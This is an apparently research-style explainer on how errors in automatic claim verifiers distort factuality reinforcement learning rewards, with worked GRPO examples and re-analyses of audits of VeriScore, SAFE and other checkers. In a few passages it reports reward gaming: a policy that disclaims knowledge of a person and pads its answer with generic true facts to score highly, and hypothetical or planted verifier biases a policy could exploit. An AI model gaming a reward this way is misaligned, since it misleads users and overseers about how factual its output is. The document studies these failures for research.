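# How claim-verifier errors propagate into factuality reinforcement learning

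## How claim checking becomes a training reward

Large language models write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. Factuality reinforcement learning is one way to train a model to make fewer false ones. The model, called the policy, answers the same prompt several times. A scoring program gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the scoring program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but there is no answer key for a biography. Factuality training therefore relies on a claim verifier, an automatic system that splits a response into short claims, looks for evidence on each claim, and labels the claim accordingly. These labels, called verdicts, determine the reward.

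Claim verifiers make mistakes, and the training algorithm treats a mistaken verdict the same as a correct one. The effect of a mistake on the policy depends on where in the process it arises and whether it recurs.

### One answer through the loop

For example, a policy receives the prompt "Tell me a bio of Marta Ilves", about an invented architect. It answers: "Marta Ilves is an Estonian architect. She trained in Tartu, the second-largest city in Estonia. In 2009 she published a memoir, *Drawing Rooms*." In this example, Ilves is Finnish and the rest of the answer is true.

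**Extraction** turns this text into a list of atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information: she is an architect; she is Estonian; she trained in Tartu; Tartu is Estonia's second-largest city; she published the memoir in 2009. If the extractor skips a claim, no later step checks it. A claim also counts twice if the extractor lists it twice in different words.

**Rewriting** makes each claim understandable on its own. "She trained in Tartu" is not a useful search query until a name replaces the pronoun. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduces a verifier for long answers of many kinds. It rewrites claims during extraction, using a language model that receives each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after. Replacing a pronoun with the wrong name can turn a true statement into a false claim that the policy never made.

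In the **search** step, VeriScore sends the rewritten claim to Google and gets back at most ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet. The results may be about another Marta Ilves. There may also be a coverage gap, meaning that the evidence needed to settle the claim is either missing from the source or present there but not among the results.

**The verdict** comes from a language model that receives the claim and the search results. Under VeriScore's rules, a claim is supported only if the evidence backs every part of it, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with any part. Everything else is inconclusive. Song and colleagues had annotators apply these labels to 320 claims. The annotators marked 176 as supported, 135 as inconclusive and only 9 as contradicted, so the researchers merged the last two groups into "unsupported". An unsupported verdict therefore usually means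 that the evidence was inconclusive, not that it contradicted the claim.

Suppose that, in the Ilves example, the verifier correctly marks the claims about profession, training and the size of Tartu as supported. It also marks "Estonian" as supported because its underlying language model associates the name with Estonia, even though the search results describe a Finnish architect. It marks the memoir claim as unsupported because no search result mentions the memoir.

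In its simplest form, the reward is the share of claims the verifier marks as supported, which here is four out of five, or 0.8. (Rewards used in practice add terms for detail and relevance.) A perfect verifier would also have given 0.8, since four of the five claims are true. The two wrong verdicts cancel in the count, so comparing average scores would not reveal them. They no longer cancel once training compares this answer with others.

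### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The design goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measures how much of a generated biography is accurate. The score is the fraction of atomic facts in the response that a chosen knowledge source supports. A language model splits each sentence into atomic facts, a retriever fetches five passages from the person's English Wikipedia page, and a second language model gets the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". FActScore checks every fact it extracts and leaves pronouns as they are. Unresolved pronouns do little harm when the retriever searches only the subject's page, but they would ruin a web search.

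Min and colleagues deliberately defined accuracy relative to a source, so a fact counts as accurate if Wikipedia supports it, whether or not it is true in the world. This is a defensible convention for measurement, but when the score becomes a reward, the policy loses credit for true statements that Wikipedia lacks.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, moved the search to the open web. It used GPT-3.5 as the language model and Google Search as the source, according to the benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025). Song and colleagues add that SAFE kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and followed it with two steps, one that resolves vague references and one that decides whether a claim is relevant enough to check. They say the relevance step also discards claims that should have been checked. *FactAlign* (2024), by Huang and Chen,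 keeps SAFE's procedure but searches Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. The number of supported claims under the two sources correlated at 0.93 and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82, which the researchers took as a sign that the change mattered little. However, these correlations don't show that the same claims got the same verdicts, which is what a training reward depends on.

VeriScore kept the web search but changed which claims are checked. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail about time and place to identify it, and ignores advice, opinion and fiction. It has no separate relevance check. Annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. However, they were asked to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, and SAFE was run without its relevance check, which normally filters its claims.

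All three were first built to evaluate finished models. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore as a reward during training. The original was too slow for this, taking about two minutes per response. They cut the average to under five seconds by running the extraction, search and verdict calls in parallel, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for both extraction and verdicts. Like VeriScore, the reward relies on search snippets rather than whole pages and gives a trivial claim the same weight as a central one.

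### From rewards to an update

The training algorithm now has to turn rewards into changes in the policy's parameters. Policy gradient methods do this by making each sampled response more or less likely, depending on how well it scored:

Δθ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is one of the sampled responses, and πθ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to that response. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇θ log πθ makes the response more likely. The advantage Aᵢ sets the size and sign of the step, so the response becomes more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

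GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind most of the work on verifier error, gets the advantage by comparing responses to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors that draws mostly on mathematics and code, give the standard form:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the group of responses sampled for that prompt, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A response that scores above the group mean gets a positive advantage, even if it is poor in absolute terms. If all the responses score the same, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing. Chen and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

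Suppose the policy writes four biographies of Ilves, and the verifier makes the same two mistakes each time, accepting the false claim "Estonian" and rejecting the true claim about the memoir whenever they appear.

| Response | Reward from the verifier | Advantage | Reward with correct verdicts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| Same, but leaves out the memoir | 1.00 | +1.41 | 0.75 | −0.26 |
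| Same, but says "Finnish" | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.49 |
| Same, but says "sculptor" | 0.60 | −1.41 | 0.60 | −1.31 |

The only biography without a false statement is not reinforced, while the one reinforced most keeps the wrong nationality and drops a true fact. If the verifier's advantages were not divided by the standard deviation, they would be 0, +0.20, 0 and −0.20, in the same order.

The advantage is also a single number for the whole response, and it multiplies the gradient of every word in it. When the second biography becomes more likely, so do both its false "Estonian" and its true "architect", and nothing in the update shows which claim raised the reward. This example covers one group for one prompt, but training uses thousands of prompts, and whether such distortions average out depends on what kind of errors the verifier makes.

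### Kinds of error

A false support is a false claim that the verifier marks as supported, and α is the share of false claims that get this verdict. A false refute is a true claim that the verifier marks as refuted or unsupported, and β is the share of true claims that get either verdict. Both rates are conditional on the truth of the claim, so a verifier that accepts everything has an α of 1 and a β of 0, whatever the mix of true and false claims.

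Min and colleagues' verifiers made both kinds of error on claims about the architect Samuel Oboh. Several accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, which Min and colleagues attribute to a bias linking names to nationalities. Wikipedia calls him a Canadian architect, and their label for the claim is "not supported" by Wikipedia, which does not prove it false. Another verifier rejected the true claim that he is an architect. It turned the claim into the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and got the answer "Vice President", which was also correct but did not match "architect".

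Studies of mathematics and code usually count false positives and false negatives over whole responses, each of which gets one verdict. A biography gets one verdict per fact, and those in Min and colleagues' sample averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the model. An α or β measured on claims is therefore not directly interchangeable with an error rate measured on responses.

For some purposes, what a verifier's errors depend on matters more than how often it errs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors may depend on whether the claim is true, but not on the prompt or on what the response contains. In factuality checking, the closest thing to random error is variation between runs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that two VeriScore runs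 on the same responses produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Even this variation is probably not strictly random, since VeriScore is likely to split a tangled sentence into claims less consistently than a plain one.

A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the response. The mistake about Oboh's nationality is an example, because it follows from the name and will recur with similar names.

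Some systematic false supports are also exploitable, meaning that the policy can produce whatever causes them often enough for training to reinforce it. As a hypothetical example, the nationality bias could become exploitable if a policy guessed from the name whenever it did not know where someone came from. A verifier that has the same bias would accept many of the wrong guesses as well as the right ones, so guessing would earn more reward than leaving the nationality out. Egashira and colleagues' controlled evidence for exploitation comes from arithmetic problems, where they planted the flaw themselves, for instance by making the verifier accept any answer that contained the word "python". The definitions also apply to factuality training, but the results need separate evidence there.

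### Bad verdicts, bad evidence and bad targets

When a reward is wrong, the verdict model is only one possible culprit, and three situations call for different repairs.

In the simplest case, the verifier's verdict is wrong given the evidence it was shown. The search results described Ilves as Finnish, but the verifier accepted "Estonian" as correct. A better language model or prompt could fix this kind of error.

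A verdict can also be right given the evidence when the evidence itself is missing or mistaken. Min and colleagues found a true claim about the memoir of the campaigner Hibo Wardere that appeared in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. A verifier confined to Wikipedia has no grounds for accepting it. Mistaken evidence can also make a false claim look true. One Wikipedia text said the film *Kick* won its director "various" debut awards, while a table listed only one. A verifier given only the text would be following its instructions if it marked the false claim as supported. A stronger language model does not help in either case, but better sources might.

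Missing evidence seems to be the more common fault, at least in FActScore's setting. Min and colleagues sorted 30 errors made by the verifier that did best on individual facts. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages held no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 20%, either other passages misled the model or it misjudged the right one. The exact split is uncertain because the sample is small and comes from a 2023 system, but the difference between missing and misjudged evidence also affects how to read later audits. Annotators in the audit by Song and colleagues, and in Amatya and colleagues' check of web verdicts, judged claims against the same search results that the verifier received. Rejecting Wardere's memoir would count as a correct verdict by that standard, even though it is a false refute when measured against the truth and adds to β.

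Finally, a claim can earn a reward it should not get even when the verdict and the evidence are both right. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the prompt asked who Leon Wildes was. The policy's response identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that few details were available to it, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues reproduced that training in shortened form and saw the same pattern in a run without the reward's relevance term. When the prompt asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the response disclaimed any knowledge of him and described what garden designers do. The factual part of its reward was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

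FActScore's human annotators could label such material irrelevant. They also used that label for facts that depended on an unsupported one, such as the statement that a programme is a television show when nothing showed that the person had appeared in it. The automatic version of FActScore only classifies facts as true or false, and VeriScore has no label for relevance either. α and β don't capture this problem, because the claims are true and the verifier correctly marks them as true. A verifier with both rates at zero would still have given the Suarez answer a high factuality score, so the reward has to be changed to fix the problem.

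## Measured error rates of claim checkers against human annotators

To measure α and β for a real verifier, researchers need audit labels, which are trusted judgements, usually by people, of claims the verifier has already scored. Many comparisons report only an agreement rate, the share of claims that the verifier and the annotators labelled the same way. Researchers can't calculate α or β from that rate alone.

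### SAFE against crowd annotators

When Wei and colleagues introduced the claim checker SAFE in 2024, they ran it on about 16,000 facts that crowd annotators had already labelled, and its labels matched the human ones 72% of the time. They then re-judged 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If those 100 are typical, SAFE was wrong in about a quarter of the disagreements, or roughly 7% of all the facts, and the annotators were wrong far more often.

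This comparison probably makes SAFE look better than it is. The facts all came from Min and colleagues' set of biographies, and Song and colleagues question whether the result extends to other kinds of text. Min and colleagues' annotators had judged each fact against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web, so some disagreements probably came from the difference in sources rather than in judgement. Wei and colleagues also did not re-judge the facts on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, so the 7% excludes mistakes they both made.

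We also can't tell from the 72% whether SAFE mostly accepted false claims or mostly rejected true ones. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, of which 620 are true and 380 false. One verifier rejects 198 of the true claims and accepts 13 of the false ones. Another rejects only 21 true claims but accepts 190 false ones. Both make 211 mistakes, for an accuracy of 79%, but the first has an α of 0.03 and a β of 0.32, while the second has an α of 0.50 and a β of 0.03. A policy trained on the first verifier's verdicts loses credit for about a third of its true claims, while one trained on the second's keeps credit for half of its false claims.

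Some benchmarks report balanced accuracy, the average of 1 − α and 1 − β. This keeps the more common kind of claim from dominating the score, but it doesn't show which error rate is higher. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) quotes a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a document supports a claim. This means α + β is about 0.45, which could come from an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.40, or the reverse.

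### VeriScore's human study

Song and colleagues' study of 320 claims, which found so few contradicted ones, also measured how well people agree on the task. Three annotators all labelled the same 50 claims, then each labelled another 90 alone. On the shared claims, all three chose the same label 82% of the time, and two of the three agreed on another 14%. Fleiss' κ was 0.73. (κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and Fleiss' version handles more than two annotators.)

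The three annotators agreed that 15 of the shared claims were inconclusive. Some were too vague to check, such as one that cited "a systematic review" without saying which. For others, the search results did not mention part of the claim or did not connect its parts. The annotators also labelled each search result separately. The top result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, and the last one 13.3%, so a verifier that reads ten results mostly reads text that neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

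Song and colleagues used these labels to compare four language models as verdict models, and GPT-4o came closest to the annotators. But 270 of the 320 labels came from a single person, and any disagreement between GPT-4o and that person counts as an error by GPT-4o, even if the person was wrong.

### An audit of 300 claims

An October 2026 audit by Amatya and colleagues does report the direction of error, and its setting is the closest to factuality training. They trained five versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different factuality method, three of which used reinforcement learning on responses the policy generated during training. They then used VeriScore to score the five trained models and the untrained one. For the audit, they sampled 300 claims, 50 from each model, with at most one per response. Of these, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to fact-seeking instructions.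 They roughly balanced the sample between claims VeriScore had accepted and rejected, and between claims a language model had labelled relevant and irrelevant to the prompt.

Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim they saw the prompt, the sentence it came from, the sentences around it, and up to ten web search results. For biographies they also saw up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article, which they judged separately. They labelled each claim "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell from evidence", and could not use their own knowledge or run a search. If the evidence covered only part of a claim, or was about someone else with the same name, the right label was "cannot tell". The analysis merged "cannot tell" with "not supported", as VeriScore does.

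The two annotators agreed on 78% of the 261 claims that both had labelled for web support (κ = 0.50), which left 203 claims with an agreed label. VeriScore matched that label on 84% of them (κ = 0.65). The agreed label was "supported" for 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted, but the annotators confirmed only 65% of its rejections.

Amatya and colleagues report percentages rather than counts, but the percentages and κ together fit only a few possible tables, all within two claims of this one:

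| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepted | 118 | 4 |
| VeriScore rejected | 28 | 53 |

In 28 of the 32 errors, the verifier rejected a claim that the annotators thought the search results supported. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's estimates of precision are, if anything, too low. The language model that judged relevance had a similar bias. The annotators agreed with it on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

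When the same verdict model read Wikipedia passages instead of web results, the annotators confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections, over 142 claims with an agreed label. The strong lean towards rejection therefore depends on the source of evidence, and an α and β measured with one source may not hold with another.

### From predictive values to α and β

The 97% and 65% are predictive values. They start from the verdict and ask how often it was right, whereas α and β start from the truth and ask how often the verdict was wrong. To convert one into the other, we also need to know how many claims the verifier accepts. Let s be the share it accepts, p the share of accepted claims that are true, and q the share of rejected claims that are false. Then:

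α = s(1 − p) / [s(1 − p) + (1 − s)q]

β = (1 − s)(1 − q) / [(1 − s)(1 − q) + sp]

VeriScore accepted about 43% of the untrained model's biography claims, or 435 of every 1,000. If 97% of those acceptances are right, 422 of the accepted claims are true and 13 are false. If 65% of the 565 rejections are right, 367 of the rejected claims are false and 198 are true. On these assumptions, VeriScore accepted 13 of the 380 false claims, so α is 0.03, and rejected 198 of the 620 true claims, so β is 0.32. These are the error rates of the first hypothetical verifier above.

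The accepted share can be averaged over responses or pooled over all claims. Amatya and colleagues report VeriScore's precision as the average, which is 35% for biographies and 62% for fact-seeking instructions. The pooled figures are 43% and 68%. These are more suitable here because α and β are rates over claims, but the headline results give the averages.

| Prompts | Accepted share | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
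| Biographies, average over responses | 35% | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Biographies, all claims pooled | 43% | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Fact-seeking instructions, average over responses | 62% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Fact-seeking instructions, all claims pooled | 68% | 0.09 | 0.15 |

In every row, VeriScore is more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. The difference between biographies and instructions is less reliable, because the audit reports p and q only for both kinds of prompt together. Every row therefore uses the same p and q, and the difference comes entirely from the accepted share. Separate audits might find that α and β are about the same for both kinds of prompt and that the predictive values differ instead.

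### What the conversion assumes

Balancing the sample by verdict does not bias p and q, because each is computed within one verdict. It does affect the 84% agreement rate, because the balanced sample is an artificial mix of claims. Reweighting the same predictive values to match the untrained model's pooled output gives agreement rates of 79% on biographies and 87% on fact-seeking instructions.

Balancing the audit by relevance is more of a problem. About 88% of the claims that VeriScore accepted in the untrained model's biographies were labelled relevant, but only about half of the accepted claims in the audit were. The others include many general statements, such as that garden designers consider the soil. If such statements are easier to verify, the 97% is somewhat too high for claims about the person. A sixth of the audit also comes from a model whose biographies shrank to a few words,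 with fewer than one claim on average, when it was trained with a method called FAITH.

The counts are also small, and the estimate of α is based on about four false supports. The 95% interval for p is roughly 0.92 to 0.99, and that uncertainty alone would put α for biographies between 0.01 and 0.09. The interval for q puts β between 0.25 and 0.38.

The most important assumption is that "supported by the evidence shown" can stand in for "true", which fails for claims like the one about Wardere's memoir. If one in five of the 367 apparently correct rejections above involved a true claim whose evidence the search missed, β would be 0.39 instead of 0.32. The assumption also means that accepting a false claim counts as correct when the search results repeat it.

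Amatya and colleagues also took all their claims from finished models, and they don't report separate error rates for the trained models and the untrained one. Their audit therefore can't show whether training made VeriScore's verdicts less reliable, or how α and β change as a policy becomes more accurate.

### A legal checker that errs the other way

In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a citation checker for legal answers. The checker splits an answer into assertions and asks a language model whether the cited passage supports each one. Two annotators with legal training, both collaborators on the project, labelled 148 assertions without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 131 of them (88.5%, κ = 0.85).

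The checker flags assertions that their citations do not fully support. Qian and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of assertions from each of its four verdicts, only one of which means "supported", so it had flagged three quarters of the sample. It caught 88% of the poorly supported assertions in the sample, and 80% of its flags were right. The high share of flagged assertions makes the checker look better at catching problems than it would in ordinary use, so the apparent α of about 0.12, the share it missed, is too low.

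The reported figures imply that the checker accepted 35 of the 131 assertions and that the annotators agreed with only 24 of those acceptances, or 69%, compared with 97% for VeriScore. If the legal checker accepted 80% of assertions in ordinary use and these predictive values held, α would be about 0.61 and β about 0.07. This example is illustrative and doesn't estimate the checker's true α, because nobody has measured the accepted share and the mix of flagged verdicts would also differ in practice. It does show that a detection rate from a balanced sample can be far from the rate a policy would encounter.

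The checker was also poor at classifying the problems it found. Its exact label matched the annotators' on 45.8% of assertions (κ = 0.28). A reward that treated "partly supported" differently from "unsupported" would contain much more error than one based only on whether the checker found a problem.

### Accuracy by model and by importance of the claim

VeriScore's results come from one verifier, and other verdict models behave differently. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on the same Japanese claims. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, has 1,913 claims, compared with 678 in the earlier Factcheck-Bench (2023). The claims come from eleven language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim as of a stated date, using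 up to ten web pages from an approved list of domains, such as government sites and newspapers. They also marked whether the claim answered the question directly (a main claim), added related information, or was irrelevant.

Niwa and colleagues removed the claims that nobody could verify in principle, then tested the six models on the remaining 1,738. The models classified each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the accuracy columns below, they read a long extract from the page the annotators cited. The last two columns give macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that counts each of the three labels equally. For the first of these, the models saw only the passage the annotators quoted, and for the second they also saw the question and the full answer the claim came from.

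| Model | Accuracy, all claims | Main claims | Related information | Macro-F1, passage only | Macro-F1, with question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.648 | 0.563 | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.754 | 0.666 | 0.352 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.725 | 0.745 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.714 |
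| Sonnet 5 | 0.746 | 0.670 | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.750 |

All six models were less accurate on main claims than on related information, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for three of them, including Sonnet 5, which had the highest overall accuracy but did worse on main claims than three of the others. The mix of true and false claims was nearly the same in both groups, so it does not explain the gap. Related claims outnumbered main claims by about 2.5 to 1. If the pattern carries over to factuality training, a reward that weights all claims equally would be least reliable on the statements the user asked for, and average accuracy would barely reflect the problem. Niwa and colleagues did not train a policy, so this remains untested.

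Niwa and colleagues don't report how often each true label received each verdict, so α and β can't generally be calculated. But alongside the collapse in the last column, the four open models, which have between 8 and 12 billion parameters, began to accept almost everything once they saw the full answer. LLM-jp-4 went from labelling 54% of claims as supported to labelling 93%, even though the prompt told it to judge only the target claim and not to treat the answer as evidence. The annotators had labelled 53% of the claims as supported. Even if LLM-jp-4 accepted every one of those, it must also have accepted about 85% of the others, assuming the shares cover all 1,738 claims. Its α, measured against the evidence, was therefore at least about 0.85.

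If a reward relies on a small open model for verdicts, showing that model the whole response may prevent most of the checking, even though the context can help it interpret pronouns and shortened names. VeriScore avoids this risk because its verdict model never sees the full response.

### Two checkers on the same Reddit claims

Goyal and colleagues ran two automatic checkers, a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises Reddit discussions. Each checked the claims against the comments that the answer quoted, other comments it listed as sources, and similar comments from the retrieved discussions. MiniCheck found no support in any of these comments for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%.

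No person labelled these claims, so neither figure is an error rate, but the overlap puts a lower limit on the errors. Both checkers flagged 8.7% of the claims, so MiniCheck alone flagged 20.1% and GPT-4o-mini alone flagged 2.3%. If each claim has a correct label, one of the checkers is wrong on each of the 22.4% where they disagree, so at least one has an error rate of 11% or more. Since MiniCheck alone flagged most of the disputed claims, either it rejects many supported claims, or GPT-4o-mini accepts many unsupported ones, or both.

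These checkers would produce quite different training signals if used as rewards, because MiniCheck would give credit for 71% of the claims and GPT-4o-mini for 89%. The gap is wider in finance, where MiniCheck flagged 37.5% of claims and GPT-4o-mini 13.5%. However, both checkers flagged more claims in finance than in any other domain, so they agree more on which domains have the most problems than on how many problems there are. Goyal and colleagues likewise trust the ordering of domains more than the rates. That ordering is of little use to GRPO, which compares responses to a single prompt and so depends on correct verdicts on individual claims.

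### When the annotators disagree

Human labels contain errors too, and the studies deal with disagreement between annotators in different ways.

| Study | Agreement between annotators | What happens when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 82% among three, κ 0.73 | Majority label, or "inconclusive" without a majority |
| Amatya and colleagues | 78% between two, κ 0.50 | The claim is left out |
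| Qian and colleagues | 88.5% between two, κ 0.85 | The assertion is left out |
| Niwa and colleagues | 94% among three sets of labels, on 50 re-labelled claims | "Supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information" |

The 94% comes from an easier task than the others, because the annotators did not have to find the evidence. Two new annotators re-labelled 50 claims after being shown the passage behind the original label, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them. Finding the right passage can be hard, so Niwa and colleagues let one annotator who finds the relevant sentence outweigh two who missed it. They also let annotators label a claim that an event did not happen as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event. Under VeriScore's rules such a claim is inconclusive, so a verifier that follows one benchmark's rules could be marked wrong on another.

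In Amatya and colleagues' audit, VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 78%, so VeriScore was about as close to each annotator as they were to each other. Its agreement rises to 84% only because that figure excludes the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed. During training, such claims still receive a verdict and count towards the reward.

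Those 58 claims could change the estimates considerably. If VeriScore had accepted half of the 300 claims in the sample, it must have rejected at least 30 of the contested ones. Counting all 58 as supported would raise β for biographies from 0.32 to between 0.41 and 0.45. Counting them all as unsupported would lower it to between 0.21 and 0.29, and α could then be as high as 0.18. This range is wider than the range from sampling error, and a larger sample would not narrow it unless the annotators also had clearer rules or better evidence.

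## True claims rejected because evidence is missing

The audits of VeriScore do not count false refutes caused by coverage gaps, where the evidence for a true claim never reaches the verifier.

### How evidence goes missing

Sometimes the source does not contain the fact. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) checked 661 claims from ChatGPT answers and could not settle 30 of them, even after searching by hand. Some concerned private details, such as a company's revenue, and others required expert knowledge of subjects like genetics. These gaps are more common when a verifier is limited to one source. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that many local politicians have no article in English Wikipedia, which leaves nothing to check their biographies against.

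In other cases the evidence exists but the search query misses it. Wang and colleagues mention the most popular bottled water brand in Israel as something that takes skill to look up, and an automatic verifier may get only one attempt. Niwa and colleagues had a language model write a single keyword query per claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, ran their searches before training to save time. They queried Google with a reference answer to each prompt, kept up to ten pages, and checked the policy's answers against only those pages. The pages are probably less likely to mention true facts that the reference answer leaves out.

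The verifier may also receive too little of the right page. Suppose a search snippet about Marta Ilves, the invented architect, ends with "In 2009 she published a memoir called". The full page would confirm the title, but the snippet does not. Longer extracts can also cause errors, because a model can overlook the sentence that matters. When Niwa and colleagues replaced the decisive passage with a long extract containing it, macro-F1 fell by 0.03 to 0.12 across their six models. Giving the models shorter extracts from up to ten pages lowered macro-F1 by another 0.05 to 0.11 for four of them, but by almost nothing for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5.

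A search can also return pages about something else with the same name. One biography prompt used by Amatya and colleagues asks about a humorist named Shaolin. A search for that name will probably return pages about the Shaolin Temple in China, which neither support nor contradict a claim about the humorist.

A page can also be too old or too new for the claim. Wang and colleagues use the example "Canada does not have a king", which was true until Queen Elizabeth II died in September 2022. A verifier that reads a 2021 copy of Wikipedia would find evidence against the true claim that Canada now has a king, so it could return "refuted" rather than "not enough evidence". A page written today could cause the opposite mistake for a claim about 2021.

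Finally, support may be spread over two documents. Wang and colleagues pair the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX with a passage that confirms only that he is the CEO. Splitting the claim into three would help, but some facts require an inference. A verifier needs to combine the dates of Aristotle's life with the date the laptop was invented to establish that he did not use one. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that standard retrieval methods struggle to recover complex evidence even when the sources support the claim.

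### How many claims are affected

Wang and colleagues gave their annotators about five automatically retrieved passages per claim. For 222 of the 661 claims, the passages did not settle whether the claim was true, so the annotators searched by hand. They found 125 of these claims true and 76 false, and could not decide the other 21. The benchmark contains 472 true claims, so a verifier that read the passages perfectly but rejected every claim they did not settle would have a β of 0.26 from missing evidence alone.

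This figure is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary sample. More than half of the answers were in the benchmark because an automatic checker had found support for less than a fifth of their claims. Choosing answers this way favors false claims, but also true claims that are hard to look up.

In Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, 559 of the 1,913 claims (29.2%) had the label "not enough information". Only two claims had no candidate page, and the average claim had more than nine, so the search nearly always found pages, but they often lacked the necessary evidence. The rules for collecting pages probably contributed, since they excluded PDF files and any site outside an approved list. The label was about as common for main claims (29%) as for related information (28%). However, nobody knows how many of the 559 claims are true, so the figure doesn't give β.

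Amatya and colleagues show how much measured precision depends on the evidence source. They took biography claims that VeriScore had checked against web results and rechecked them with the same verdict model against the person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and the drop was about twenty points for every model that wrote long answers.

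The averages they report imply roughly the following breakdown for the untrained model, which made about 28 claims per biography:

| Evidence found | Claims per biography |
|---|---|
| Both web and Wikipedia | 5 |
| Web only | 7 |
| Wikipedia only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 15 |

If the web verdicts are right, a verifier that used only the Wikipedia article would reject about 58% of the true claims that the web supports. Gaps in Wikipedia explain only some of these rejections. The retriever cut the article into 25-word windows, which can separate a fact from its context, and annotators who saw passages from the same article disagreed with 22% of the rejections. Some claims that only the web supports may also be false.

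Changing the evidence source also changed how the training methods ranked. With web evidence, the models trained with FactGRPO and FLAME had slightly lower precision than the untrained model. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and FLAME learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With Wikipedia evidence, both models had higher precision than the untrained one, and the difference was statistically significant for FactGRPO. The choice of source could therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about whether FactGRPO had helped.

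Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they changed the evidence source. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the verdict model, β was 0.33 using Wikipedia and 0.26 using web pages, while α hardly changed (0.40 and 0.38). The effect may be smaller partly because their claims covered many topics and their verifier was not limited to one person's article.

Replacing Wikipedia with the sources it cites would create other gaps. Walden and colleagues studied Wikipedia articles about notable people and found that the publicly accessible cited sources did not support about 27% of the annotated claims in the body of the articles.

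### Penalise, ignore or give partial credit

VeriScore merges "not enough evidence" with "refuted", so a reward based on the share of supported claims penalises a true but undocumented claim as much as an invented one. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedic text written by a language model, keeps the labels separate. Its prompt allows "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim, because a verifier without this rule tends to treat missing evidence as contradiction. Separating the labels affects training only if the reward treats them differently.

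The table below roughly estimates the effects of the alternatives from Wang and colleagues' counts. Evidence was missing for 26% of the true claims and 48% of the false ones, excluding the 30 claims they never settled. The table assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes when it has evidence, and that supported claims earn 1 and refuted claims earn 0.

| Credit when evidence is missing | Average for true claims | Average for false claims | Difference |
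|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (penalise) | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 (partial credit) | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 1 (penalise only contradictions) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

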